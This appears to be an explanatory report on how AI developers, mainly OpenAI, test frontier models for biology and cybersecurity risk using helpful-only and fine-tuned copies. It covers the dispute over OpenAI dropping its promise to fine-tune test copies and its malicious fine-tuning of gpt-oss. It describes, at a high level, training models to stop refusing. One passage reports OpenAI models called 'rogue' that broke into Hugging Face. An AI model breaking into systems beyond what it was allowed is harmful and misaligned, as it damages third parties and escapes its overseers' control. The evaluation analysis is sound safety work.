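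Removing refusals matters most when the questions are openly about weapons. The released version of deep research, a product that searches the web and writes reports, scored 0 percent on the practical steps in a set of biological threat questions because it refused to answer. The version without refusals or browsing scored above 20 percent in every category, according to OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*.

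On more ordinary questions, the helpful-only version sometimes scored lower than the shipped one. In a test on fixing mistakes in published laboratory protocols, o3-mini scored 18 percent without safety training and 23 percent as shipped. The shipped versions of o1 and deep research also did slightly better than their helpful-only versions. The test has only 108 questions, so a five-point difference may be due to chance. Still, testers can't assume that a helpful-only version shows a model's full ability, because developers may put more work into training the product.

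For Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic similarly tested several snapshots with normal safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. Its policy at the time still required basic fine-tuning to reduce refusals, and the helpful-only snapshots served that purpose. These snapshots don't show whether Anthropic also trained a copy on biology or hacking.

### What OpenAI meant by custom training

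In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI wrote that it had used several ways of eliciting capabilities, including "custom training where relevant". In the o1 and o3-mini system cards, it listed custom model training, scaffolding and prompting, again "where relevant". These descriptions don't show whether OpenAI found custom training relevant to biology or to cybersecurity.

The deep research card is inconsistent about training. OpenAI's list of the methods it tried includes custom scaffolding and prompting but not training. A little later, OpenAI says it aims to test the "worst known case" using techniques "like custom post-training, scaffolding, and prompting". This second passage appears almost word for word in the o1 and o3-mini cards, so OpenAI probably reused it. It is better evidence of OpenAI's general aims than of what OpenAI did with deep research.

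OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* is the first of the five to explain the term. It says that the elicitation methods included custom post-training "(e.g., to create a 'helpful-only' model)". OpenAI may have done other custom training too, but this is the only example it gives, and every specially trained version of o3 or o4-mini in the biology and cybersecurity results is a helpful-only model.

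A remark about persuasion in the deep research card suggests that OpenAI already thought of elicitation mainly in terms of refusals. In one test, deep research tries to talk another model into giving it money. OpenAI left the research version out of the results because the model does not refuse this task, so "the production models represent the maximum capability elicitation". That follows only if refusals were the only thing limiting the model's performance. A copy trained on thousands of successful attempts to obtain money might have done much better than the production model, which got a payment in 36 percent of conversations.

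In the part of the GPT-4o card on medical uses, OpenAI explicitly says that it did not use sophisticated prompting or task-specific training to improve the results. GPT-4o answered 89.4 percent of one set of medical exam questions correctly without any worked examples in the prompt. Two older models specialised in medicine, Med-Gemini and Med-PaLM 2, scored 84.0 and 79.7 percent with a few examples.

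This comparison doesn't show how well GPT-4o would have done after medical training, and an attacker who wants a specialist would start from the newest model available. The comparison is therefore a limited argument against specialised test copies, although a new general model may outperform an older specialist without extra training.

### The fine-tuned GPT-4o

The one fine-tuned model appears in a test of whether AI agents could do a laboratory assistant's computer work. The three tasks were to use AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes; find a published Ebola virus sequence in a public database; and order DNA from Twist, a company that makes synthetic DNA. Some models worked through a web browser with a scaffold from Ranger, a software testing company.

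OpenAI compared the fine-tuned GPT-4o with 15 other combinations of model and setup in the o3-mini card. These are the most useful ones for comparison:

| Model | AlphaFold | Ebola sequence | DNA order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with browser | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with browser | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| o1, shipped | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| o3-mini, shipped | 0% | 100% | 0% |
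| o3-mini, helpful-only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini with browser, shipped | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| o3-mini with browser, helpful-only | 0% | 92% | 92% |

The fine-tuned GPT-4o was the only model to complete the AlphaFold task. OpenAI said the model could occasionally complete a task but often got derailed. On the other two tasks, it did worse than several models that OpenAI had not labelled as fine-tuned, including the older GPT-4 Turbo.

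The AlphaFold score is weak evidence that fine-tuning can bring out an ability that newer models don't show. If 10 percent means one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The table also has no result for an ordinary GPT-4o without the browser. The closest comparison, GPT-4o with the browser, differs in both tools and training, so readers can't tell from these scores what the fine-tuning added.

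OpenAI describes these scores as success rates over ten attempts, but ten attempts can't produce a rate of 83 or 92 percent. Both would fit twelve attempts, with ten and eleven successes. OpenAI also labels the scores "pass@10", which usually means the chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. By that definition, a score of 10 percent would mean that the model had a 90 percent chance of failing all ten tries.

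The biggest gap is that OpenAI did not describe the training data. The label "fine-tuned" could mean that OpenAI trained the copy on laboratory work (which would make it a task-specific fine-tuned model), on using computers in general, or on answering without refusals.

The same three scores had already appeared in the o1 card in December 2024, so OpenAI evidently carried them over to the o3-mini card. The biology tests in the deep research card of February 2025 include neither the laboratory test nor the fine-tuned GPT-4o. By then GPT-4o was well behind OpenAI's best models, so even a careful test of a fine-tuned GPT-4o would not have put an upper limit on what a fine-tuned o1 or o3-mini could do.

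In the last two rows, the version of o3-mini without safety training completed the DNA order in 92 percent of attempts with the browser, while the released version never did. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but refusals are the most likely cause. If so, removing them had a much larger effect on this task than any effect visible in the fine-tuned GPT-4o's scores.

### Failures that training might have fixed

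Several low scores in these cards come from problems that have little to do with the ability being tested. METR's guidelines call these spurious failures.

The clearest case is a test in which o3-mini had to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's engineers. The model scored 0 percent both with and without safety training. OpenAI suspected that it followed instructions poorly and used the wrong format for tool calls. It kept calling a tool that did not exist, even though the testers repeatedly showed it the right format. OpenAI tried to fix this with prompting and reported the score of 0 percent. A short round of fine-tuning on the correct format would have been an obvious next step, and Anthropic's policy at the time included tool use in its minimum fine-tuning.

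This test was one of five that OpenAI used to judge whether a model could automate AI research. OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium rather than High for autonomy, partly because the model did poorly on tests of real research work. So a score that was probably too low counted as evidence that the model was less dangerous. Correcting the score might not have changed the rating, since doing well on one coding test doesn't show that a model can automate research.

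A better scaffold made a large difference in another test from the same card. o3-mini solved 39 percent of a set of real software problems with a simple public scaffold and 61 percent with OpenAI's own tools. The second figure comes from a slightly different version of the model, but that is unlikely to explain most of the 22-point gap.

In cybersecurity, o1 did worse than the earlier o1-preview. Given 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, o1 solved 13 percent of the college-level ones, compared with 25 percent for o1-preview. OpenAI rated both models Low for cybersecurity and attributed most of the gap to o1-preview being better at following instructions. It could have tested this explanation by training a copy of o1 to follow the test's instructions and checking whether the gap disappeared.

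METR had similar difficulties when it tested an early version of o1 for OpenAI. With a basic scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than a public model. METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by letting o1 choose between six options at each step. With the adapted scaffold, o1 did better than the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had done with the basic one, and about as well as people given two hours per task.

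METR did not consider this result a good upper bound on what fine-tuning or further scaffold work could achieve. It estimated that around 70 percent of the remaining failures were spurious, such as using the tools incorrectly. It also had not been told what format o1 had learned for using tools. Without that information or the ability to train the model, an outside tester can fix only some of these failures.

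### Close to the High threshold

These weaknesses mattered more as the models improved. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that, based on several of its biology tests, its models were close to giving novices real help with known biological threats, which would take them past its High threshold. It expected models to cross that threshold soon, and it repeated the warning in April, when it concluded that o3 and o4-mini were still below it.

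OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3 and o4-mini, and they gave a mixed picture:

- The helpful-only models scored above 20 percent in every category of the long questions about biological threats. OpenAI noted that this test was close to saturation, meaning that it could no longer tell strong models apart.
- All the models beat the average human score of 40 percent on 350 questions about laboratory problems in virology.
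- Only the helpful-only o3 with web browsing beat the median expert score of 42 percent on fixing laboratory protocols. None reached the experts' combined score of 54 percent.
- On questions about practical knowledge that rarely gets written down, none reached the experts' combined score of 80 percent.

The results were somewhat below the experts' combined scores, but the strongest version had already passed the median expert on the protocol questions. A fine-tuned copy would have been most informative here. If OpenAI had trained o3 on thousands of similar protocol problems and the score had barely changed, it would have had much better grounds for placing the model below High. If the score had risen well past 54 percent, the Safety Advisory Group would have faced a difficult decision, although answering such questions well doesn't show that a model can help a novice in a laboratory.

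The finding on cybersecurity was firmer. OpenAI built two simulated networks and tested whether o3 and o4-mini, with and without refusals, could break into them. Neither model could break into either network on its own or with a rough plan from OpenAI. They succeeded only when OpenAI gave them part of the solution code. Fine-tuning would have had to close a larger gap here. However, o3 solved 59 percent of the professional-level problems in a separate set of hacking challenges, up from 13 percent for o1 a few months earlier.

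### What silence in a card can show

A system card is a summary and may leave out some tests, so a developer may have tested a fine-tuned copy even if the card contains no score for one. But outsiders can't count an unreported test as part of the published case for the developer's decision. When OpenAI placed o3 below High, its published evidence on biology came from shipped and helpful-only models.

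If a report doesn't mention a test, that is still some evidence that the developer did not run it. A low score from a well-trained copy of the model would strengthen the developer's argument that the model is safe, so the developer would usually want to publish it. A high score would be more awkward to publish, but under OpenAI's rules it should also have led to a higher rating.

A test report that doesn't mention fine-tuning is stronger evidence that the developer did none if developers usually disclose such tests. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company fine-tuned a copy of its model for testing, and a 60 percent chance that it would report the test if it had. If the company's report doesn't mention fine-tuning, the chance that it fine-tuned a copy falls to about 29 percent. If the company would report such a test only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls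 only to about 44 percent.

When several system cards in a row don't mention fine-tuning, each additional one is weaker evidence that none was done, because they may all reflect the same habit of leaving out details of elicitation. Companies can also have good reasons for leaving these details out, since a precise account of how to train a model to help with pathogens could help people who want to cause harm. But OpenAI could report that it had fine-tuned a copy of the model, how many examples it used and how much the score rose without publishing the examples.

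A section on elicitation, like those in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon, answers the question of what was fine-tuned only if it explains what testers trained the model to do. A useful card would have a row for each version of the model and a sentence on the training data. OpenAI nearly did this for the fine-tuned GPT-4o, but left out the sentence on training data.

### Treating a model as past a threshold

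In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the lower weapons threshold. It had not yet determined that the model needed those protections.

OpenAI did the same that July with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI still treated it as High in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards for that level. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* says this was the first time OpenAI had done so.

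It is unclear whether the test results had changed much since April. The analysis *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* found that the new system performed similarly to models like o3 on OpenAI's dangerous capability tests, but Transformer wrote that the system appeared to present a greater risk on certain tests. If the scores were similar, the different decision mostly reflects a change in how OpenAI handled uncertainty. In April OpenAI treated models near the threshold as below it, and in July it gave a similar model the stronger safeguards. The new system's access to tools may also have influenced the decision.

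The Safety Advisory Group had earlier shown a smaller degree of caution with o1 and o3-mini. It gave each shipped model the same risk levels as its research version, even though the shipped model refused many dangerous requests. But the research versions' ratings still depended on how well testers had brought out their abilities, whereas a precautionary decision can protect against a gap in the testing itself.

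OpenAI has since treated more of its models as High, and in more categories:

- OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* places gpt-5-thinking at High in biology and chemistry, with a reference to the decision on ChatGPT agent.
- OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity.
- OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* extends High to both categories for the first time in the company's Instant series.

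Once a developer treats a model as High, testing a fine-tuned copy can no longer raise its rating to High. In the earlier invented example, the company would apply strong safeguards to the model that scored 49 without waiting to find out that fine-tuning could raise its score to 66. This takes less work than training a copy for every danger and is safer than relying on a weak test, but some harmless models get restrictions they don't need.

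The precaution works only for the category it covers. OpenAI did not treat ChatGPT agent as High in cybersecurity or AI research, so in those categories it still relied on the system's limitations, and the usual doubts about elicitation still applied.

Fine-tuning also matters less when a model has already shown the dangerous ability. A fine-tuned copy might do even better, but the original model's result would still stand. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was treating one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High at the time.

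That dispute was about what the threshold meant, so more fine-tuning would not have resolved it. A model meets the threshold if it can develop exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that a plain reading suggested the models had reached Critical, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used covered all severity levels.

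For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms the Critical rating in cybersecurity, which leaves no higher level to rule out in that category.

### Ruling out the next threshold

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI still has to rule out Critical for its models. The review *GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI assessed Astra as High but not yet Critical. Anthropic similarly ruled out its higher threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons, for Claude Opus 5.5. Both companies already apply strong protections because of the lower threshold. Their claim that a model is below the higher threshold again depends on what testers could not get it to do.

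The case for fine-tuning is in some ways stronger at the higher thresholds. The experts and well-resourced teams considered there could probably fine-tune a stolen model, unlike the novices at the lower thresholds, so a test without fine-tuning is a worse match for what they could do.

Developers also have less reason to be cautious at the higher level. After treating ChatGPT agent as High, OpenAI could still sell it with extra safeguards. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has promised in its framework to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard. Wrongly treating a model as Critical would be far more expensive, so a company is more likely to want firm evidence first. Still, OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in August 2026 before it had such evidence on cybersecurity, so a company can act early even when this is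 costly.

OpenAI's older cards describe how it tested for novel weapons before any of its models had reached High. Biosecurity and chemistry experts from the company Signature Science tried to use the research version of o1 to design new threats. They rated 22 of 34 scenarios as Medium risk and 12 as Low. They found that o1 could summarise published work on novel threats but gave no significant help, beyond what existing resources offer, in designing feasible ones.

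Two months later, experts from the same company found that deep research was noticeably better at connecting ideas from different parts of biology. They analysed 31 scenarios and again found none at High or Critical. OpenAI said the model still could not give answers that were both new and technically feasible.

The experts in these exercises could follow up on promising answers, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. But they worked with a research version of the model that OpenAI had not described as trained for design work. Their findings are good evidence of what a skilled person could get from the model by talking to it, but weaker evidence of what that person could get from a copy trained on a large collection of design problems.

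There are reasonable objections to training such a copy. The most relevant training data would be expert designs for new biological weapons, and collecting them for a test would create a serious danger. The designs would also be hard to grade, because nobody could safely build them. And if a model is very far below the threshold, a few thousand examples are unlikely to raise it to the level of a leading specialist.

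The first two objections apply mainly to training directly on weapons. A company could instead train a copy of the model on difficult but harmless design problems, such as improving an industrial enzyme, and measure how much the copy improves on similar problems it has not seen. A small gain would support the claim that the model is well below the higher threshold. A large gain would give the company a reason to keep a wider margin, though it would not prove that the model had crossed the threshold.

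## The 2025 criticism and OpenAI's answer

In early 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI had promised to test task-specific versions of its models and did not seem to be doing it. The Financial Times raised the same point that April, and four days later OpenAI published a new framework without the promise. OpenAI's public reports contain no such tests of its newer models, and its change log does not mention dropping the promise. OpenAI probably didn't run the tests, but nobody outside the company has proved this.

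### Adler's argument

Adler used to lead dangerous capability testing at OpenAI, according to the podcast interview *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Adler, 2025). He made his case in the blog post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, which compared the companies in a chart.

Adler's main concern was task-specific versions of AI models, each trained for one dangerous ability, such as designing a novel bioweapon. Only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and Adler called its vision "truly laudable and great". But after reviewing the public reports, he found it unclear whether OpenAI was following through. He concluded that AI companies were underestimating the risks their models could pose.

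Adler's former job makes him a good judge of what the promise meant. It matters less for judging whether OpenAI kept the promise, because he based that part of his argument on published reports.

His conclusion also depends on how much fine-tuning adds, which a company that has never made such a copy doesn't know.

Adler wanted all leading companies to test task-specific versions, but he argued that those unwilling or unable to do so could still make many smaller improvements. He wrote in the comments that companies sometimes already have internal versions of a model that specialise in one field, and that they don't seem to test those either. Testing them could be one smaller improvement, and it would be much cheaper than making a new version because the company has already paid for the training. A company could also fine-tune for just one danger in each generation of models, starting with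 the danger where its scores are closest to a threshold.

### The replies to his post

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team had helped start the work on dangerous capability tests in 2022, was surprised and sad that task-specific fine-tuning was still not the norm almost three years later. He recalled warning back then that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. He said everyone had agreed that they would use weaker methods at first and get to fine-tuning eventually.

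Kokotajlo's "worse than useless" warning applies better to low scores, which can give a company false confidence that its model is safe. It is too harsh for tests that do find a dangerous ability.

Another commenter argued that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people later build better scaffolds, which increasingly affect what the model can do. Adler agreed that scaffolds matter and that the commenter was generally right about the most capable version.

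This reply points to a limit of fine-tuned tests, since even a company that fine-tunes a copy of its model for every danger will miss techniques that outsiders invent the following year. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, suggests adding a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of how much the measured score would rise with better elicitation. Testing a fine-tuned copy would help set the buffer, because testers would at least know how much one serious attempt had raised the score.

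### The Financial Times report

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers of o3 had only days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

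The report also covered fine-tuning. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse such as developing biological weapons, which require custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts. It had run such tests only on older, less capable models, so it was unclear how o1 or o3-mini would perform under similar conditions. The o3-mini system card mentioned only that GPT-4o could solve a particular biology task after fine-tuning. This matches OpenAI's system cards, although "could solve" overstates the result, because the model succeeded 10 percent of the time.

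Adler, in his comment to the newspaper, praised OpenAI for setting a high bar and added that "if it is not following through on this commitment, the public deserves to know". The quotation appears in Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, a summary of the newspaper's report.

Short testing periods and missing fine-tuning are separate problems, but short testing makes it more likely that fine-tuning is skipped. In a few days, testers can run existing questions on a finished model, but they can hardly prepare and test fine-tuned copies. OpenAI could avoid the rush by preparing the fine-tuning data in advance and training copies of the model before it is finished.

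However, that would be open to another of the report's criticisms. Former staff objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of models still in development, and one of them called it bad practice to release a different model from the one tested. This criticism barely applies to o3-mini. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* says the company used a near-final checkpoint only for red teaming (having people try to make the model misbehave) and two persuasion tests. It ran all other evaluations on the final model, which differed from the checkpoint by small improvements in post-training.

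Outside testers were still complaining about time more than a year later. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some said they had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Researchers often had to share one access point to the model, with capped usage. These testers can ask the model questions but presumably can't train it, so any test of a fine-tuned model would have to come from the developer.

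### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered the Financial Times by saying that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient, according to The Decoder. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. According to Outsource Accelerator, OpenAI also insisted that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

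On fine-tuning, OpenAI's position was that no standard requires it, and that the company follows best practices and documents them transparently.

Adler's complaint concerned a standard OpenAI had set for itself. The beta framework, which contained the promise, was still in force when the company replied. No general rule required developers to fine-tune a test copy, but that would answer a different complaint, that OpenAI had fallen below an industry standard.

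Automation doesn't replace the missing tests either. It helps a company run the same questions on many models, but it doesn't supply the expert data needed to fine-tune a model.

A few days later, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and politics, that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous". The spokesperson suggested that it was not very fair to describe testing as reduced, and pointed to the new Preparedness Framework, which no longer contained the promise Adler was asking about.

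In an informal remark, an OpenAI engineer who posts as roon wrote that OpenAI had to write more model cards because progress was so fast, and that its preparedness tests were "more to certify that models aren't dangerous" than to show off what the models could do. *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem* quotes the remark and takes it to mean that a rough approximation is good enough for this purpose.

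The elicitation a company does to advertise a model's scores is enough for a model far below a threshold. Otherwise, certifying that a model isn't dangerous takes more elicitation, because the company has to show that serious attempts to bring out a dangerous ability have failed, whereas it needs only one good result to advertise a score.

### Adler's objection to the new framework

When OpenAI published version 2 on 15 April 2025, Adler wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The new text no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, and OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes.

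*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes him as "overall happy" with the update, which he said was probably a lot of work and not strictly required. He also accepted that people could disagree about whether tests of fine-tuned models were necessary. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, he thought it better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it. He asked OpenAI to be clearer about having backed off.

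This is a modest request. OpenAI could have met it with a line in the change log saying that it would now fine-tune test copies only where it expected attackers to be able to train the model, and why. Critics could then have debated whether the change was wise, but they first had to compare the two frameworks to find it.

The timing made the omission look worse. Mowshowitz noted that the new framework took effect right before OpenAI released o3. Under the beta, o3 would have been the next major model covered by OpenAI's promise of fine-tuned copies.

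### How press accounts blurred the point

Most press coverage focused on other changes. Goldman and Kahn's headline was about OpenAI no longer treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Their article gave more space to that change and to a clause letting OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Some experts they cited praised the clearer risk categories, while others saw a race to the bottom.

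Goldman and Kahn reported Adler's objection in one sentence, writing that the framework "no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models". This is accurate but incomplete, and a reader could take it to mean that OpenAI would stop testing fine-tuned products before selling them. Obsolete more clearly described a promise to test models fine-tuned to perform better in risky domains such as bioengineering. Neither account mentioned that version 2 still gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights.

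Accounts of the Financial Times report made Adler sound more certain than he was. Outsource Accelerator wrote that OpenAI might be underestimating the worst risks "by skipping key evaluations", but in the quotation it printed, Adler said only that the public should know if OpenAI was not keeping its commitment. City AM's headline, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, could suggest that OpenAI had abolished tests, but the article described less time for them.

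The release of GPT-4.1 added to the confusion. OpenAI released it in the same week as version 2, without a system card, explaining that it wasn't a frontier model. CyberScoop contrasted GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's "previous fine-tuned models", which had come with safety reports, and wrote that OpenAI distinguishes between testing frontier models and testing fine-tuned ones. The article then quoted Adler on "testing finetuned models", so a reader could easily conclude that he wanted a safety report on GPT-4.1.

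He was talking about copies that a company trains to be dangerous and never sells. OpenAI could have published a full system card for GPT-4.1 without making any such copies, and it could have made and tested such copies of o3 without publishing anything about GPT-4.1.

### What other reviewers found

Others shared Adler's view that the published evidence was thin. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from March 2025, reviewed leading developers' disclosures and found that the developers rarely evaluated models both with and without safeguards, did not use standardised methods, and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy.

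OpenAI gave scores for both shipped and helpful-only models, so the complaint about versions mostly doesn't apply to its system cards. The complaint about vagueness is justified, especially where OpenAI mentions custom training without explaining it.

In a harsher post on the new framework, AI Lab Watch quotes the beta's sentence about fine-tuned versions for each misuse vector and says that OpenAI "ignored the 'fine-tuned' part". It offers no inside evidence for this, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o may be a partial exception. AI Lab Watch also calls OpenAI's published information on elicitation inadequate and expects little improvement from the new promise to publish results.

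The same blog, AI Lab Watch, also criticised other developers. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* cites Anthropic's statement that its scores on some tests are not directly comparable with METR's. It assumes that Anthropic elicited less from the model, and says that Anthropic may have had a good reason but should explain it. This is a guess about one set of scores, but it shows a problem with comparing published results, because two testers can give the same model different scores and readers may not know which of them tried harder to elicit its capabilities.

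Mowshowitz argued that because OpenAI now fits its tests to the access it expects attackers to have, a test result clears a model only under those conditions. He suggested that OpenAI state the conditions with the rating, for instance that the model is below a threshold as long as nobody can fine-tune it. This would take almost no effort, and OpenAI would also know when a rating no longer applied.

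The companies soon relied less on low scores in biology. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a later post by the person who wrote the AI Lab Watch criticism, notes that within three months Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities. They then based their case for safety on filters that block harmful answers and on security against theft of the weights. The change doesn't prove that the earlier tests were wrong, because the models had also improved.

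### Whether OpenAI ran the tests

Critics claimed that OpenAI did not run the tests it had promised, did not report them, and withdrew the promise without notice. The evidence that it didn't run the tests is indirect.

OpenAI's own reply is some of the best evidence that it did not fine-tune copies of o1 and o3-mini for the tests. The company could have said that it had, even without giving the results. In the published accounts, it said instead that nothing required fine-tuning and that it documented its practices transparently. If it does, the lack of any fine-tuned o1 in its system cards suggests that there wasn't one.

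That inference depends on OpenAI's documentation, which may be incomplete. A former employee told Obsolete that details about safety procedures were "very siloed" even inside the company, and that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had followed through, or who was working on it. A team might therefore have trained a test copy that OpenAI didn't describe properly in the card. It seems at least as plausible that nobody trained one because nobody was clearly responsible. OpenAI replaced its head of Preparedness in July 2024, and his successor had also left the role by April 2025.

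An independent audit could have settled the question. OpenAI had promised in the beta that qualified third parties would audit its scorecard evaluations, but AI Lab Watch says OpenAI ignored that commitment too. In version 2, OpenAI brings in outside evaluators only if it decides that a deployment warrants them.

Lack of skill is unlikely to be the explanation. Later in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to see whether a malicious actor could make it dangerous, and METR (2025) reviewed its methods. This shows that OpenAI could do such fine-tuning when it planned to publish a model's weights, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI had done the same for o1 or o3-mini.

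### Whether it reported them

The claim that OpenAI did not report such tests is much easier to check, and OpenAI's system cards support it. Apart from the unexplained scores for the fine-tuned GPT-4o, the cards from August 2024 to April 2025 contain no biology or cybersecurity results that OpenAI attributes to models fine-tuned for specific tasks.

It is less clear whether this broke a promise, because the beta did not commit OpenAI to publishing its results. Obsolete writes that OpenAI had committed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to run safety tests before releasing frontier models and to publish the results at launch. That makes secrecy harder to defend, but a company could publish scores for a helpful-only model and say it had kept such a commitment. OpenAI also sometimes published results late. It released deep research weeks before the safety report, in which it called the product a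 frontier model.

### Whether it withdrew the promise without notice

The promise is missing from version 2 of the framework and the change log does not mention its removal, which settles most of the dispute. Mowshowitz independently warned readers not to rely on the change log because it was incomplete.

"Withdrew" needs one qualification, since OpenAI kept fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights it plans to release. It greatly narrowed the promise but did not abandon fine-tuning. "Without notice" is also slightly too strong, because OpenAI published the new text and one item in the change log pointed readers to the passage on elicitation. But that item described the passage as more detailed, so readers had little reason to expect a weaker commitment.

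None of this shows that OpenAI meant to hide the change. OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete that the departing head of Preparedness had been closely involved in preparing the new framework. He had moved to another job about three weeks before it came out, so work on the revision was under way before the Financial Times report, which appeared four days before version 2. OpenAI could still have changed the sentence on fine-tuning at the last minute because the report had made the promise embarrassing.

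## OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss and METR's review

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, as version 2 of its framework suggests. It concluded that neither copy reached its High threshold. METR reviewed the method and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all of METR's most urgent recommendations, but OpenAI did not tell METR which scores would have counted as High.

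*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls the procedure malicious fine-tuning. Developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates are of little use because anyone can train an open-weight model to stop refusing.

### The assumed attacker

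OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results on tasks) and the ability to collect specialist data. The attacker could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

The seven-figure budget of OpenAI's hypothetical attacker is far larger than the 1 percent of training cost in Anthropic's first policy. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, and 1 percent of it would be $42,000. OpenAI's attacker has at least $1 million, almost a quarter of the original cost. At the top of the seven-figure range, the attacker could afford the computing for the whole training run, so only a lack of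 expertise and data could stop them from building their own model.

Wallace and colleagues do not report how much computing power OpenAI used to train its own malicious copies of gpt-oss, so readers can't tell whether those copies got as much training as this attacker could pay for.

The scenario also leaves out some ways the model could become more dangerous. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Someone with few resources could then start from that model, but OpenAI did not ask METR to consider such cases.

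OpenAI did not adversarially fine-tune gpt-oss for its third category, AI self-improvement. It considered the model well below the High threshold and thought a little more training would not help much, since the model had already been trained on many software and research tasks. It tested only the released model and a helpful-only version in this category.

### How OpenAI trained the copies

OpenAI first made a helpful-only version of gpt-oss by giving it extra reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general science questions.

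OpenAI also trained the biology copy to search the web, answer biology questions and find mistakes in laboratory protocols. It added the protocol exercises because early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts on this task.

OpenAI trained the cybersecurity copy on 264 hacking challenges, most of them at high school or college level. In each one, the model has to exploit a flaw or break a code to recover hidden text. OpenAI saved the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites with published solutions.

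Both copies are task-specific fine-tuned models. OpenAI outlined what it had trained them on, which it had not done for the fine-tuned GPT-4o in its earlier system cards. It did not publish their weights, and it left out details that could help an attacker repeat the work.

### Scores before and after training

The table compares the released model with the copy trained for each field. OpenAI shows most of the exact scores only in charts.

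| Test | Expert score | Released gpt-oss-120b | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | 0%, because it refuses | Above the experts |
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | Between the two |
| Mistakes in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median) | Below the experts | Below the experts |
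| Mistakes in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts | Below the experts |
| Professional hacking challenges | Not measured | Below o3 | Slightly higher, 3 points below o3 |
| Breaking into simulated networks without help | Not measured | 0% | 0% |

The biology copy improved substantially on many tests, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain to removing refusals and adding web browsing. OpenAI found no further gain comparable to the 17 right answers that training on similar questions added in the earlier invented example. On ProtocolQA, the copy still scored below the experts despite training on similar problems.

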